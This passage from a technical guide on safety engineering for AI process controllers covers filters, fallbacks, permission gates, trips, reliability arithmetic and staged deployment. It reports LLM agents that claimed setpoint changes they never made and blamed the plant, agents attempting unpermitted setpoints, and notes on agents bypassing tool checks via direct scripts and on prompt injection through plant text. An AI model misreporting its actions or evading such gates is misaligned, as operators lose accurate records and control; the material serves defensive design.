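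The remedy is a second measurement, because the filter applied its equation correctly and improving the mathematics would not help. CISA recommends alternative sensor output as one safeguard where AI actively updates control logic. With two pressure transmitters, the filter can use the higher reading and raise an alarm when the readings differ by more than 0.1 bar. With three, it can use the middle reading. The temperature at the top of the column provides another check, since a liquid of known composition boils at a higher temperature under higher pressure.

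The proof also assumes that the filter predicts the next pressure correctly. *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (2025) shows how prediction error weakens the guarantee. In the column, if each prediction can be wrong by up to e bar, the pressure can exceed the limit by up to e divided by g. With an error of 0.05 bar and g = 0.2, the excess can reach 0.25 bar, so the filter can only guarantee a maximum of 5.25 bar, which is above the alarm. At 5.25 bar, the filter requires a fall to 5.20, but the error adds 0.05 and the pressure stays where it is. An engineer who needs the pressure to stay below 5.0 bar would have to set the filter's limit to 4.75. Choosing a small g for caution increases the possible excess. With g = 0.5, the same error would allow an excess of only 0.1 bar.

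Unmodeled delays are a common error in process plants. Suppose the pressure takes over two minutes to respond to the steam valve, but the filter's model assumes that it responds immediately. At 4.5 bar the filter allows 2 points of extra steam. The pressure still reads 4.5 bar one minute later and two minutes later, so the filter allows another 2 points each time. It has now allowed the same 6 points that it refused at the start. If the AI keeps adding as much steam as the filter allows, the pressure passes 5.0 bar in the ninth minute and peaks at about 5.02. The overshoot is small here, but it grows with the delay.

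### When no permitted action is safe

Sometimes every available action breaks the condition. Suppose the pressure is 4.9 bar when the cooling water fails. The filter requires the next pressure to be at most 4.92 bar, but even the largest permitted cut in steam would leave it at 5.05 bar. The equation then has no solution, so the software needs an instruction for that case.

Using a barrier function is easy once an engineer has a valid one, but *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies finding one as the hard part of the method. From every state inside the boundary, some action within the equipment's limits must keep the process inside. "Pressure below 5.0 bar" does not meet this condition on a column whose cooling can fail, because the boundary would also have to account for how much cooling is left and how fast the steam valve can close.

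*Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method for learning a safety filter without a process model. Its numerical tests include the quadruple tank, a standard control benchmark in which pumps feed four connected tanks. On that system, the tests cover only holding the process steady, which is far easier than handling a pump failure.

A plant therefore needs a designated fallback. On the example column, the fallback could close the steam valve as fast as possible and return control to the ordinary pressure loop. The last accepted setpoint may have been safe only while the cooling worked, so keeping it is a risky default, though a simple one. *From Detection to Action* (2026) describes a system in which language models write recovery plans after a fault. Fixed software checks each plan against interlocks, operating limits and the process dynamics,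 and the system uses a designated fallback if no plan passes.

### Switching to a simpler controller

The Simplex architecture builds a fallback into the design from the beginning. A complex controller runs the process for performance, and a simpler one, which engineers have analysed and tested thoroughly, is the backup. Small decision software monitors the process and switches to the simpler controller while that controller can still keep the process safe.

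Deciding when to switch from the AI to the simple controller is difficult. Suppose rate limits prevent the AI from raising the column's pressure faster than 0.04 bar a minute, the decision software checks once a minute, and the simple controller needs four minutes to stop a rise. The pressure can then rise for five minutes, or by 0.2 bar, after the last check that found it acceptable. To keep the pressure below 5.0 bar, the software must switch at 4.8 bar.

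That removes the top half of the AI's pressure range, where the extra output probably is. If the simple controller could stop the rise in one minute, the switch could happen at 4.92 bar instead. A faster backup controller can therefore increase production more than a better AI. Neither threshold covers the pump failure, in which the pressure rises much faster than 0.04 bar a minute, so the trip still has to handle that case.

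Switching between the AI and the simple controller can disturb the plant, because each switch moves the steam valve. If the software switches at 4.8 bar in both directions, the simple controller lowers the pressure to 4.79 bar, the AI resumes and raises it to 4.8, and the software switches again. A better rule returns control to the AI only when the pressure has fallen below 4.6 bar and at least 30 minutes have passed, and requires an operator's decision after the third switch in a shift. The simple controller should also start from the valve's current position, so that the valve does not jump at the handover.

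A barrier filter can cause similar trouble without any switch. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, warn that a filter can make a stable controller oscillate, drift without bound or settle at an unwanted resting point. They propose tuning the controller and the filter together. They demonstrated this on obstacle-avoidance problems with linear systems, which differ considerably from controlling a distillation column. The warning is still useful to anyone who plans to buy an AI controller from one vendor and a filter from another.

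### Google's cooling systems

Data-centre cooling was an early example of such limits on working equipment. Gamble and Gao (2018) recall in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that DeepMind and Google built an AI system in 2016 that recommended ways to save energy. By August 2018, a successor directly controlled the cooling in several Google data centres under operators' supervision.

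Every five minutes, DeepMind's system took readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use. According to DeepMind's announcement, quoted by ITWeb, the AI chose the actions that would use the least energy within a set of safety constraints. It sent them to the data centre, where the local control system verified them. ITOps Times reported that the system had eight safety mechanisms in all.

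The local check matters most for a chemical plant. An error in the cloud, or in the connection to it, would have to pass a check on site before it could move equipment. But the check would add little if it used the same faulty sensor or copied the same mistaken limits.

DeepMind and Google then tried the approach in other companies' buildings. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes live experiments at two sites with Trane Technologies, which provides building-management systems. The AI reduced energy use by about 9 and 13 per cent. Satisfying the constraints was one of the challenges. The AI recommended setpoints for the existing controllers to follow. It discarded actions it predicted to be unsafe, then chose the remaining action with the lowest predicted energy use. If no safe action remained, it returned control to the building's existing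 sequence of operations, as a Simplex design would.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this evidence as two field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout. It does not count Google's own data centres as a case of reinforcement learning without a public first-hand source confirming that they used it. The existing cooling sequence was a safe fallback because it could run the building indefinitely, but in a hazardous plant, a column that has lost its cooling may have no such fallback short of a shutdown.

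### When the limit becomes the target

If the AI takes all the steam the filter allows for ten minutes, the example column reaches 4.95 bar, and the filter is in effect controlling the column. The column has then lost the margin that used to absorb ordinary disturbances. Suppose the pressure fluctuates around its average with a standard deviation of 0.05 bar. About one reading in 30,000 exceeds 5.0 bar when the average is 4.8 bar, compared with about one in six when the average is 4.95 bar.

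The engineers can restore the margin by capping the AI's targets at, say, 4.85 bar and leaving the filter at 5.0. They should also count how often the filter intervenes, because a filter that changes the AI's action once a week is catching mistakes, but if it changes every action, the AI's objective conflicts with the filter's limits.

In the simulated distillation tests described earlier, Rosenthal found how much trouble a missing margin can cause. A gate sat between the language-model agent and the predictive controller. For each new pair of purity targets, the gate copied the simulated column, ran the copy forward 30 minutes and checked the result against nine constraints. If the copy violated any of them, the gate blocked the proposal and substituted the last targets it had accepted.

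The gate blocked 590 of 1,839 proposals, 534 of them because the product's purity specification lay exactly on a safety limit. After a disturbance, the controller settled less than 0.07 percentage points above the limit, so the gate blocked even a proposal to keep to the specification. In 221 cases, it blocked the specification and then substituted the same specification. At one operating point, it blocked the first proposal in all 50 runs, and each run ended there because the gate had no earlier target to substitute. One run at another operating point ended the same way.

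The gate was still useful. It replaced 318 harmful proposals with the correct specification. At the two operating points where the agent behaved worst, it cut the largest accumulated error from 11.5 to 0.8 and from 9.5 to 0.6. At these points, the agent wrongly treated the purity of a disturbed column as the new target and kept lowering the target as purity fell. The gate accepted the first reductions because each looked harmless for the next 30 minutes. By the time it intervened, the last accepted target had also drifted down, so the gate stopped the decline but did not restore the product's purity.

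Rosenthal concludes that the first improvement should be to move the specification inside the limit, by a margin based on how far the controller overshoots. The test probably makes the gate look better than it would in a real plant, because its forecasts came from an exact copy of the simulated column and so contained no model error.

### Verification of request

Some AI systems run outside the plant's control network, for example in a vendor's cloud. NAMUR, an association of automation users in the process industries, has designed a procedure for this case, which its recommendation NE 178 calls verification of request. The outside system cannot write to a valve or a setpoint, so it sends a request, which the plant's own software examines in steps.

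Pakala and Diedrich (2024), in *Modelling of NOA 178 Verification of Request concept*, describe the sequence:

1. The plant's server authenticates the sender and checks that it may make requests.
2. The server tests the request against true-or-false rules that the plant's owner has written.
3. The software translates the request, such as "stop the water supply", into a change to a particular valve.
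4. It checks whether the plant is in a fit state to carry out the change. It may refuse if the necessary staff are absent, for instance.
5. It confirms that the change is still needed and possible. If a request involves several changes and one is impossible, it rejects them all.

The software records every request and reply with a timestamp. In Pakala and Diedrich's demonstration with a single water tank, an outside application could only request that the inlet valve open or close. The software allowed the valve to close only if the water level was above the midpoint between the tank's minimum and maximum. If those levels were 20 and 80 centimetres, it would accept a request to close the valve at 60 centimetres and refuse the same request at 40. A clamp would allow both requests, because "closed" is a permitted valve position in each case.

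NAMUR has since published NE 178, which was a draft at the time. Valve World Expo's *Newly published NE178 NAMUR Open Architecture Verification of Request* adds that the sender can track its request's progress without being shown how the plant works internally. This protects the owner's know-how and gives an intruder less information to use.

The procedure can catch only what the owner's rules check for. On the example column, a rule that checks the pressure but not the cooling-water flow would accept a request for 4.9 bar during a pump failure. The plant's state can also change between the check and the moment the valve moves, so the control system's clamps and filters must still apply to a request that has passed.

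### Permission gates for language-model agents

Developers usually give a language-model agent its limits as written instructions, such as "never set the pressure above 5.0 bar". Such an instruction is only part of the text from which the model produces its answer, and the model may misread it, give it too little weight or fail to apply it to an unusual case. A limit check in the control software, by contrast, blocks a request for 5.1 bar every time.

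Other text that an agent reads can also keep it from following the instruction. Alarm messages, shift logs and maintenance notes might contain a sentence that an attacker wrote to look like a command. Vyas and colleagues consider this a credible threat once a model takes in plant text.

Good instructions are still worth writing. At the worst operating point, the agent followed the falling purity in six in ten runs, but in none after Rosenthal added one clarifying instruction to the prompt. If one instruction can make that much difference, though, a plant cannot rely on the wording of a prompt to prevent a release.

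The most detailed advice on enforcement comes from *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026), which draws on agents that operate instruments at the Advanced Photon Source, a large X-ray research facility near Chicago. It recommends treating an agent as a fallible operator and refusing any request outside the permitted range before it reaches the hardware. On a chemical process, a late refusal may be useless, because closing a valve that has let in too much steam for a minute does not remove the heat.

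If the checks are built into the tool that the agent normally uses, the agent could bypass them by writing a script that connects directly to the equipment. Du and colleagues favour placing a gateway between the agent's computer and the control system. The gateway gives the agent read-only access by default and opens only the channels that a task needs, whatever software the agent's computer is running. They also recommend locking each instrument so that an agent and a person cannot command it at once, and letting operators revoke the agent's lock.

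Joo and Kim (2026), in *Narrow and Deep*, tested such a gate on real equipment, an air-handling plant in South Korea that dries air for a test chamber. The agents could change setpoints only through a safety layer, which checked in order:

- whether the setpoint was on the list for that run
- whether the value was within its range
- whether a person had recently made a change
- whether the change respected limits on step size, hourly change, cumulative change and waiting time

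The layer then wrote the value, read it back to confirm it, and recorded the command whether it had accepted or refused it.

In 14 runs the agents sent 61 commands to the layer, and it refused 25. Of those refused, 15 were for setpoints not allowed in that run, nine exceeded the cumulative limit and one exceeded the step limit. The agents reached the target range in 12 runs, and all setpoint changes went through the layer.

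Joo and Kim told the agents the goal but left them to discover from the refusals which setpoint they could change and within what limits, so the refusals do not show that the agents ignored their instructions. In 11 cases the agents tried to change the chilled-water setpoint, which they did not have permission to do. The idea was sensible, since the plant's documentation advises adjusting that setpoint along with the supply air, and an experienced operator might have had the same idea.

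A refusal that gives a reason helps an honest agent correct its behavior, but it also reveals where the limits are. Ghanem (2026), in *Adaptive Dynamic Security for Operational Technology Against AI-Powered Attacks*, notes that an attacker can learn from a control that always reacts at the same threshold. Joo and Kim's layer disclosed its limits through refusals, while NE 178 keeps internal details from the sender. The first approach suits an agent inside the plant's network, and the second suits a request from a vendor's cloud.

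The agents' reports were less reliable than the gate. In at least four of the 14 runs, they described setpoint changes they had not made. One agent sent no command for 3 hours and 10 minutes, yet reported five changes and said it had read back the values for four of them. When it noticed that the setpoint had not moved, it attributed this to the plant. An operator who relied on its messages would have believed that the chamber was under active control. Joo and Kim conclude that the safety layer's log should be the record of what happened, rather than the agent's account.

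## Automatic trips and safe states

The filters and gates described so far run in or alongside the ordinary control system, so a fault there can disable them. The safety instrumented system should still work because its sensors, logic and valves are separate.

A large site usually has several of these systems. Lundteigen (2026), in *Safety Instrumented Systems*, a chapter of a Norwegian university textbook, describes three common kinds: one shuts down individual process units, one can shut down the whole facility including its main power, and one detects fire and gas. Keeping them separate prevents one failed controller from disabling them all.

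### What a stop rule contains

Engineers specify each trip in writing before they build it. The rule for the example column might look like this (the details are illustrative):

| Element | Example column |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Overpressure bursts the column and releases flammable vapour |
| Measured variable | Pressure at the top of the column, from the trip's own transmitter |
| Threshold | 6.0 bar |
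| Action | Close the steam shut-off valve within 10 seconds |
| Safe state | Steam off, pressure below 5.0 bar and able to stay there |
| Restart conditions | Cause found, cooling-water flow confirmed, manual reset by an authorised person |

IEC 61511, the process industry's standard for these systems, requires much more. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, counts 27 items. They include the expected causes and frequency of demands, the interval between tests, the response time and the highest acceptable rate of false trips. The specification must also identify states that are safe separately but dangerous together. For example, it may be safe for one unit to stop accepting liquid, and safe for the unit upstream to keep sending it, but not both at once.

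A trip cannot respond to a hazard that nobody measures. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) cites a 2004 explosion at a Glasgow factory, where gas leaked from corroded underground pipes into a basement. The basement had no gas detector, and no alarm sounded.

The response time matters because the pressure keeps rising while the trip acts. If the pressure rises by 2 bar a minute, the sensor and logic take 2 seconds and the steam valve takes 10 seconds to close, the pressure reaches 6.4 bar before the steam stops. If the steam valve sticks and takes 40 seconds, the pressure passes 7.0 bar and the relief valve opens. In that case the slow steam valve has made the trip fail, even though the sensor, logic and threshold were correct.

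Engineers usually design a trip to act when it loses power or its signal. On the example column, a spring closes the steam valve unless an electrical signal holds it open. Perez notes that this is the dominant industry practice, though IEC 61511 does not require it. One drawback is that a blown fuse stops production. The design suits only equipment that is safer when off. A cooling pump that must keep running in an emergency needs a backup power supply instead.

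### When stopping is dangerous

Cutting the steam makes the example column safer, but many processes can't be made safe by simply shutting something off. Lundteigen notes that some chemical plants must keep operating until a reaction is complete, because stopping midway could let the reaction run out of control. A nuclear plant must keep its cooling water flowing.

*Lessons Learned for AI in Plants* describes a plant that made polyethylene from high-pressure ethylene gas, where an immediate shutdown would probably have destroyed the compressor building and killed everyone inside. Rathwell recalls that by 1980 advanced digital controllers could stabilise fast processes better than operators could. If the reactor's controller failed, continuing to run was also dangerous, because an operator could not correct the pressure quickly enough to prevent the gas from decomposing violently, which was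 known to break windows a mile away.

The engineers responded with fast automatic sequences that identified the plant's current state and then lowered the pressure gradually, held it, or resumed high-pressure circulation. Rathwell's account is one engineer's recollection, without test results, but the problem is general. Perez explains that an abrupt halt can release the heat, pressure and reactive material that a running process controls.

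Each step in such a sequence needs a confirmation, and a response if the confirmation does not arrive. For example, if no signal confirms within ten seconds that a valve has closed, the sequence might vent the vessel to the flare. The sequence must also run on equipment that does not depend on the AI, because an AI failure may have caused the shutdown.

People who ask for a "kill switch" on an AI controller may want to disconnect the AI, which leaves the process running under ordinary control, or to stop the process, which starts a shutdown sequence. A button that cuts the power to everything may not do either safely.

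A safe state must also last. In July 2013 a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil was parked on a slope above Lac-Mégantic in Quebec. According to Perez, its hand brakes were too weak to hold it alone, so it also relied on air brakes that a running locomotive kept pressurised. When the locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down, as railway instructions directed. The air pressure leaked away, the train rolled into the town, and 47 people died. The example column's safe state would have the same weakness if it relied on a pump that someone might switch off an hour later.

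### Why restart needs its own authority

A trip removes the immediate danger but may leave its cause in place. Suppose the column's cooling pump has failed and the trip resets itself as soon as the pressure falls below 6.0 bar. Steam returns to a column without cooling, the pressure rises and the trip acts again. The trip is now working as a crude pressure controller, and the valve could stick on any cycle.

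The control system can make a restart even more dangerous. While the shut-off valve is closed, the ordinary controls detect too little vapour and fully open the ordinary steam valve. If someone then resets the trip, the column receives full steam at once. The restart procedure should disconnect the AI and close the ordinary valve before anyone can reset the trip.

Aviation regulators apply a similar rule to whole fleets. The US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 and lifted the ban in November 2020, after specifying the corrections each aircraft needed before it could fly. The grounding order set no return date, as Perez points out, and the fleet returned once there was proof that the risk had been removed.

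A plant can apply the same principle on a smaller scale. A shift supervisor might authorise a restart after a trip whose cause is known and corrected, while a restart after an unexplained trip would need approval from a process engineer who is not responsible for that week's production. The AI should never be able to reset a trip. The company can also return the column to ordinary control the same afternoon and keep the AI off while engineers take a week to find out whether it contributed to the trip.

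### How reliable a trip is

A trip may go unused for years. If its valve seizes in March, nobody may know until the next test or the next emergency. For a trip with one sensor, one logic unit and one valve, a common approximation gives the average probability of failure on demand:

average probability of failure on demand = undetected dangerous failure rate × test interval ÷ 2

The chance of a hidden failure is almost zero just after a successful test and rises to roughly the failure rate times the test interval just before the next one. The average over the interval is half that value.

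Suppose the example column's trip has 2 undetected dangerous failures per million hours. With a yearly test (every 8,760 hours), its average probability of failing on demand is 0.000002 × 8,760 ÷ 2, or about 0.009. With a test every three years, it is about 0.026.

The standards group these probabilities into four safety integrity levels, or SILs. The table applies to trips with no more than about one demand a year. For more frequent demands, the standards use dangerous failures per hour instead.

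| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Failures when called on |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | Up to 1 in 10 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | Up to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | Up to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | Up to 1 in 10,000 |

The column's trip meets SIL 2 when tested every year, but the same equipment meets only SIL 1 when tested every three years. A manager who postpones the test to avoid interrupting production is therefore changing the safety design.

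The formula assumes that failures occur at a constant rate and that every test finds and fixes every fault. It also leaves out design mistakes, such as an incorrectly entered threshold. Lundteigen gives this as one reason the standards attach rules as well as numbers to each level. A SIL 3 trip, however high its calculated reliability, needs stricter methods for hardware, software and procedures than a SIL 1 trip.

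More frequent testing helps only up to a point if the plant keeps running with the trip bypassed during each test. Suppose a test takes eight hours. With one test a year, the bypass adds about 0.001 to the average probability of failure, for a total of about 0.010. With monthly tests, hidden failures contribute less than 0.001, but the 96 hours of bypass each year contribute 0.011, so the total rises to about 0.012. Testing during planned shutdowns avoids this problem.

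### Voting between sensors and the cost of false trips

A trip with several sensors needs a rule for disagreements, which engineers call voting. Suppose each pressure transmitter has a 1 in 500 chance of missing a real high pressure, and falsely reports one once in 20 years. If the transmitters fail independently, the common arrangements compare as follows:

| Arrangement | The system trips if | Chance of missing a real high pressure | False trips |
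|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | It reads high | 1 in 500 | 1 in 20 years |
| One out of two | Either reads high | 1 in 250,000 | 1 in 10 years |
| Two out of two | Both read high | 1 in 250 | Very rare |
| Two out of three | Any two read high | About 1 in 80,000 | Very rare |

Two-out-of-three voting is popular because a single faulty sensor can neither cause a trip nor prevent one. But the calculated chances of a miss are too low, because identical transmitters can fail together if they share a blocked pipe or if the same technician calibrates them all wrongly. If 5 per cent of the failures affect every transmitter at once, the chance of a miss cannot fall below 1 in 10,000 in any of these arrangements.

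Extra sensors also don't make the valve more reliable. On the example column, the sensor accounts for 0.002 of the trip's 0.009 probability of failure, so even perfect sensors would only reduce the total to 0.007. A second shut-off valve would help far more. Two-out-of-three voting is still worth having here, mainly because it prevents false trips.

If a false trip costs two days' production worth £50,000 a day, a single sensor that trips falsely once in 20 years costs an average of £5,000 a year. One-out-of-two voting doubles that to £10,000. False trips can also make a plant less safe, because each requires a shutdown and a restart, which can be more hazardous than steady running. Lundteigen notes that in some systems an unneeded move to the "safe" state can be dangerous. Frequent false trips also tempt staff to bypass the trip.

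### What the AI does to the risk calculation

A layer of protection analysis combines these reliabilities. It starts with how often a cause occurs and multiplies that frequency by the probability that each safeguard fails. Before the AI arrives, the example column has a cooling failure or similar upset once in ten years. The operator's response to the alarm fails one time in ten, the trip one time in 100 and the relief valve one time in 100:

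0.1 per year × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1 in a million per year

That is ten times better than the company's target of 1 in 100,000. Suppose an AI controller then raises the usual pressure from 4.8 to 5.0 bar. A brief loss of cooling that used to peak at 5.1 bar, below the alarm, now peaks at 5.3 bar. Demands on the safeguards rise from once in ten years to once a year, even though nobody has changed the safeguards.

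| Situation | Demands per year | Alarm response fails | Trip fails | Relief valve fails | Major releases per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 in a million |
| AI runs closer to the limits | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Alarm response also earns no credit | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Trip also bypassed 5% of the time | 1 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.01 | About 6 in 10,000 |

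With the AI, the column exactly meets its risk target, with no margin left. If operators can no longer respond reliably to the alarm, the risk is ten times the target. If staff also bypass the trip for 5 per cent of the year, its average probability of failure rises from 0.01 to about 0.06 (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01), and the risk is about 60 times the target.

The same bypassing would have been tolerable before the site installed the AI. With one demand in ten years and a working alarm response, it would have raised the frequency to only 6 in a million. A site can therefore exceed its target without changing its maintenance habits, because the AI has used up the margin that made those habits acceptable.

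The multiplication is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. If the trip closed the same steam valve that the ordinary controls adjust, one stuck valve could both cause the high pressure and stop the trip from working. The alarm on the example column shares a transmitter with the ordinary controls, so it cannot be counted as a safeguard when that transmitter causes the problem. If the transmitter reads dangerously low once in 20 years, this cause alone adds 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 5 in a million per year, which is half the target.

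The example treats all causes as one for simplicity. A real analysis gives each cause its own row and adds up the results. In a worked example by Lundteigen, several causes together would overpressure a tank once in 833 years, but the criterion allows this only once in 10,000 years. Adding another safety function with a failure probability of 0.05 reduces the frequency to about once in 16,700 years.

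A similar change in demand rate happened at a small refinery that used no AI. *Requirements for IEC 61511 best practice compliance* (Grone, 2019) describes a heater there with a trip for low fuel-gas pressure. The designers expected one demand in about 30 years and specified SIL 1. Budget cuts later reduced scheduled maintenance of a gas filter from four times a year to once. The filter clogged, and the heater tripped five times in five years. At one demand a year, the recalculated requirement was SIL 3.

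The staff had tested the trip regularly throughout, but the tests could not have revealed the problem because the trip still worked as designed. An auditor found it in the maintenance records. Grone works for Schneider Electric, which sells safety services, but the arithmetic does not depend on that. If demands become 30 times as frequent, the trip's permitted failure probability falls by a factor of 30, from 0.02 (SIL 1) to about 0.0007 (SIL 3).

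Since 2016, IEC 61511 has required companies to monitor the demand rate on each trip and compare it with the design assumption. This requirement is especially useful for AI, but counting demands can be a slow way to detect a change. If upsets on the example column rise to one a year, there is a 37 per cent chance that none occurs in the first year. Engineers can detect the rise sooner by also counting smaller events, such as each time the pressure exceeds 5.1 bar.

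### How much credit an ordinary control system can earn

Under IEC 61511, a designer may count a basic process control system that does not meet the standard as a safeguard, but may assume it reduces the frequency of an accident by a factor of ten at most. This means a failure probability no lower than 0.1. Lundteigen explains that a designer cannot argue that an ordinary control system is more reliable than the weakest acceptable safety function. If the control system caused the event, the designer cannot count it as a safeguard against that event.

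The second limit applies to the control system as a cause of accidents. A designer may not assume that it fails dangerously less often than once every 100,000 hours, or about 11 years.

These limits apply to an AI controller and its software limits if they run in the ordinary control system. The analysis must then assume that a safety filter has at least a 0.1 probability of failing on demand, even if its vendor believes it fails only once in 1,000 demands. The filter and the alarm cannot each be credited with a separate tenfold risk reduction if they depend on the same transmitter or processor, because one fault could disable both.

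The limits do not show that an AI controller is as reliable as an ordinary one. Even after four years without a dangerous failure, about the length of the ENEOS record described earlier, the dangerous failure rate could be as high as 0.75 a year at 95 per cent confidence. Without better evidence, it is still cautious to assume that the AI will cause at least one demand a year.

### Bypasses and attacks

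Some bypasses are unavoidable. A technician may have to disable a trip to test its transmitter, and a pump with a low-flow trip could not start unless someone could bypass the trip during start-up. Lundteigen describes the principle that alternative measures must compensate for any safety function that is out of service, and that someone must monitor those measures until the function is back in service.

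In the worst case in the table, staff bypass the trip for about 18 days a year, and those days account for more than four-fifths of the year's risk. The plant could switch the AI off and return the column to 4.8 bar whenever the trip is bypassed. If this brings the demand rate on those days back to one every ten years, the year's total risk falls from about 6 in 10,000 to about 1.5 in 10,000. This is still above the target, but the plant loses only about 18 days of the AI's extra output a year.

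A bypass should have a named approver and an expiry time, and it should stay visible on the operators' screens. The AI must not be able to request or create one, since an optimiser that can raise output by running near the trip pressure could also raise it by disabling the trip. The company should keep a running total of bypass hours for each trip, as it should for the small risks added by separate projects.

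An attacker can disable a trip. In 2017 investigators found malware, later named Triton, that targeted the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant, reportedly in Saudi Arabia. Perez describes it as built to reprogram those controllers, which are meant to bring the plant to a safe state. The investigators found it only because it accidentally shut the plant down. In 2020 the US Treasury sanctioned a Russian government research institution that it connected to the malware.

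A layer of protection analysis does not cover such an attack, because it assumes that safeguards fail by chance and independently. An attacker can disable the trip first and then raise the pressure. Only the relief valve, which contains no software, would still protect the example column. The attack is also a strong reason to prevent an AI controller from writing to the safety system, because anyone who took over the AI could use that connection.

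### Whether AI belongs inside a safety function

The case for using AI in a safety function is that it might detect danger earlier than a threshold can. The example column's trip does not respond to a failing pump until the pressure reaches 6.0 bar, while a model could combine the pump's vibration, the water flow and the column's temperatures. NTNU's *Incorporating artificial intelligence (AI) in Safety-critical systems for CO2 capture, injection, and storage* similarly argues that AI could give early warning of a drift towards a hazardous state. It adds that some of these features need to be part of the safety system.

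It also states that the current standards, IEC 61508 and the process industry's version based on it, IEC 61511, explicitly exclude AI. Lundteigen gives several reasons why AI conflicts with IEC 61508. Training data define a model's task only implicitly, so engineers have no full specification to check the model against. They also cannot review its code as they would ordinary software. The model's workings are hard to understand, and its behaviour may be unpredictable if the training data were incomplete.

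Trip logic is easier to test than an AI model. A technician can check the column's trip logic by feeding it one signal just below 6.0 bar and another just above. A model with 20 inputs, each with only ten possible values, has 100 billion billion input combinations, too many to test. IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from a British engineering institution, concludes that engineers will need alternative safety arguments because AI methods differ so much from the methods in conventional standards.

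The main international document on the subject is ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024, reissued unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). It is a technical report, so it informs engineers but sets no requirements. One of its examples classifies AI by its role:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | On the example column |
|---|---|---|
| A | Part of the safety system in operation | A model decides when to trip, or diagnoses faults in the trip valve |
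| B | Used only to develop the safety system | A model drafts the trip logic |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | The AI controller changes how often the trip faces a demand |
| D | Outside the safety function and isolated from it | A model writes production reports |

TR 5469 gives a change in the demand rate as its example of level C. An AI controller can therefore be relevant to functional safety even if it has no connection to the trip and the company calls it "not a safety system".

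The scheme also divides AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology using existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, and no adequate methods are known for Class III. Deep-learning models are more likely to be in Class II or III. At levels A to C, the scheme allows only models that finish learning before they enter service, which rules out a controller that keeps learning on the live column.

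Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig, who work on the standards, expect AI inside trips only in rare cases (*AI and Functional safety*, 2024). They say it would need extra stages, such as data preparation and monitoring for drift, that existing safety standards do not cover. Their design, adapted from TR 5469, resembles the Simplex architecture, with a backup that can do little more than bring the process to a safe state. To build trust, they propose that a human decide when to switch to the backup. Waiting for a human decision would not suit the example column's fastest upset, which leaves 24 seconds between the alarm and the trip.

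A safer arrangement is to let the AI request an early shutdown but never delay or prevent the ordinary trip. If the model misses a failing pump, the trip still acts at 6.0 bar, so the risk calculation does not need to assume any risk reduction from the model. However, the model can cause false trips. If it checks the column every five minutes, it makes about 105,000 decisions a year, so even one false alarm in 10,000 would cause about ten unnecessary shutdowns. A plant could begin by having the model alert an operator instead of requesting a shutdown.

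ISO and IEC are developing a three-part technical specification, TS 22440, to succeed TR 5469. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project listing from the German standards body, says that Part 1 will contain formal requirements, including some for using conventional safety functions to keep an AI system safe. The example column uses this arrangement. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes Part 2 as guidance. Part 3, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to the listing for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*.

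The EU's Machinery Regulation, which is due to replace the current machinery directive in January 2027, allows AI in safety functions. It requires an independent body to assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning, and machinery with such systems built in. The wording leaves room for dispute over whether this covers a model that was trained before delivery and no longer changes. The regulation also covers only part of a chemical plant. A compressor counts as a machine, but the distillation column beside it does not, because it has no powered moving parts.

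## Moving an AI controller from trial to live control

The risk calculation for the example column allows the AI to cause about one demand a year on the safeguards. The company has no operating record to support that figure when it first considers the AI, but it can build one by giving the AI authority in stages and deciding after each stage whether to continue.

### Five stages of authority

The table shows one way to do this on the example column. The tests and signatories are illustrative.

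| Stage | What the AI may do | Evidence collected | Who signs at the end | What sends the project back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Control a simulated column | Output, limit violations, responses to simulated faults | Lead control engineer | Any run in which the AI itself pushes the pressure above 5.0 bar |
| Engineering review | Calculate moves that nobody carries out | Comparison with past and live plant data, hazard review | Process-safety engineer from outside the project | A move that nobody can explain, or no clear benefit |
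| Advisory running | Recommend setpoints to the operator | Each recommendation, the operator's decision and the reason | Site manager, with the shift supervisors' agreement | Repeated rejections for the same reason, or no sign that operators are checking |
| Supervised closed loop | Move the setpoint between 4.7 and 4.85 bar while an operator watches | Filter interventions, disconnections, alarms, rehearsed returns to ordinary control | Site manager and process-safety engineer | An alarm that the AI caused, or a failed return to ordinary control |
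| Routine use | Move the setpoint between 4.6 and 5.0 bar | Running count of demands and near misses | Site manager, for one year at a time | More demands than the risk calculation assumes, or a change to the plant or model |

In simulation, engineers can make a cooling pump fail repeatedly, which they would not do on a real column. Advisory running exposes the AI to real weather, feed and sensors, while a person decides whether to move the valve. Only closed-loop running, in which the AI moves the valve itself, tests the handover to ordinary control and the AI's response to situations created by its own earlier moves.

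A project that fails a stage should return to the stage where engineers can correct the fault, which may be several steps back. If the AI handles a feed change badly in closed loop, it probably needs more training in the simulator. The retrained model must then pass the review and advisory stages again, because operators have never checked its recommendations.

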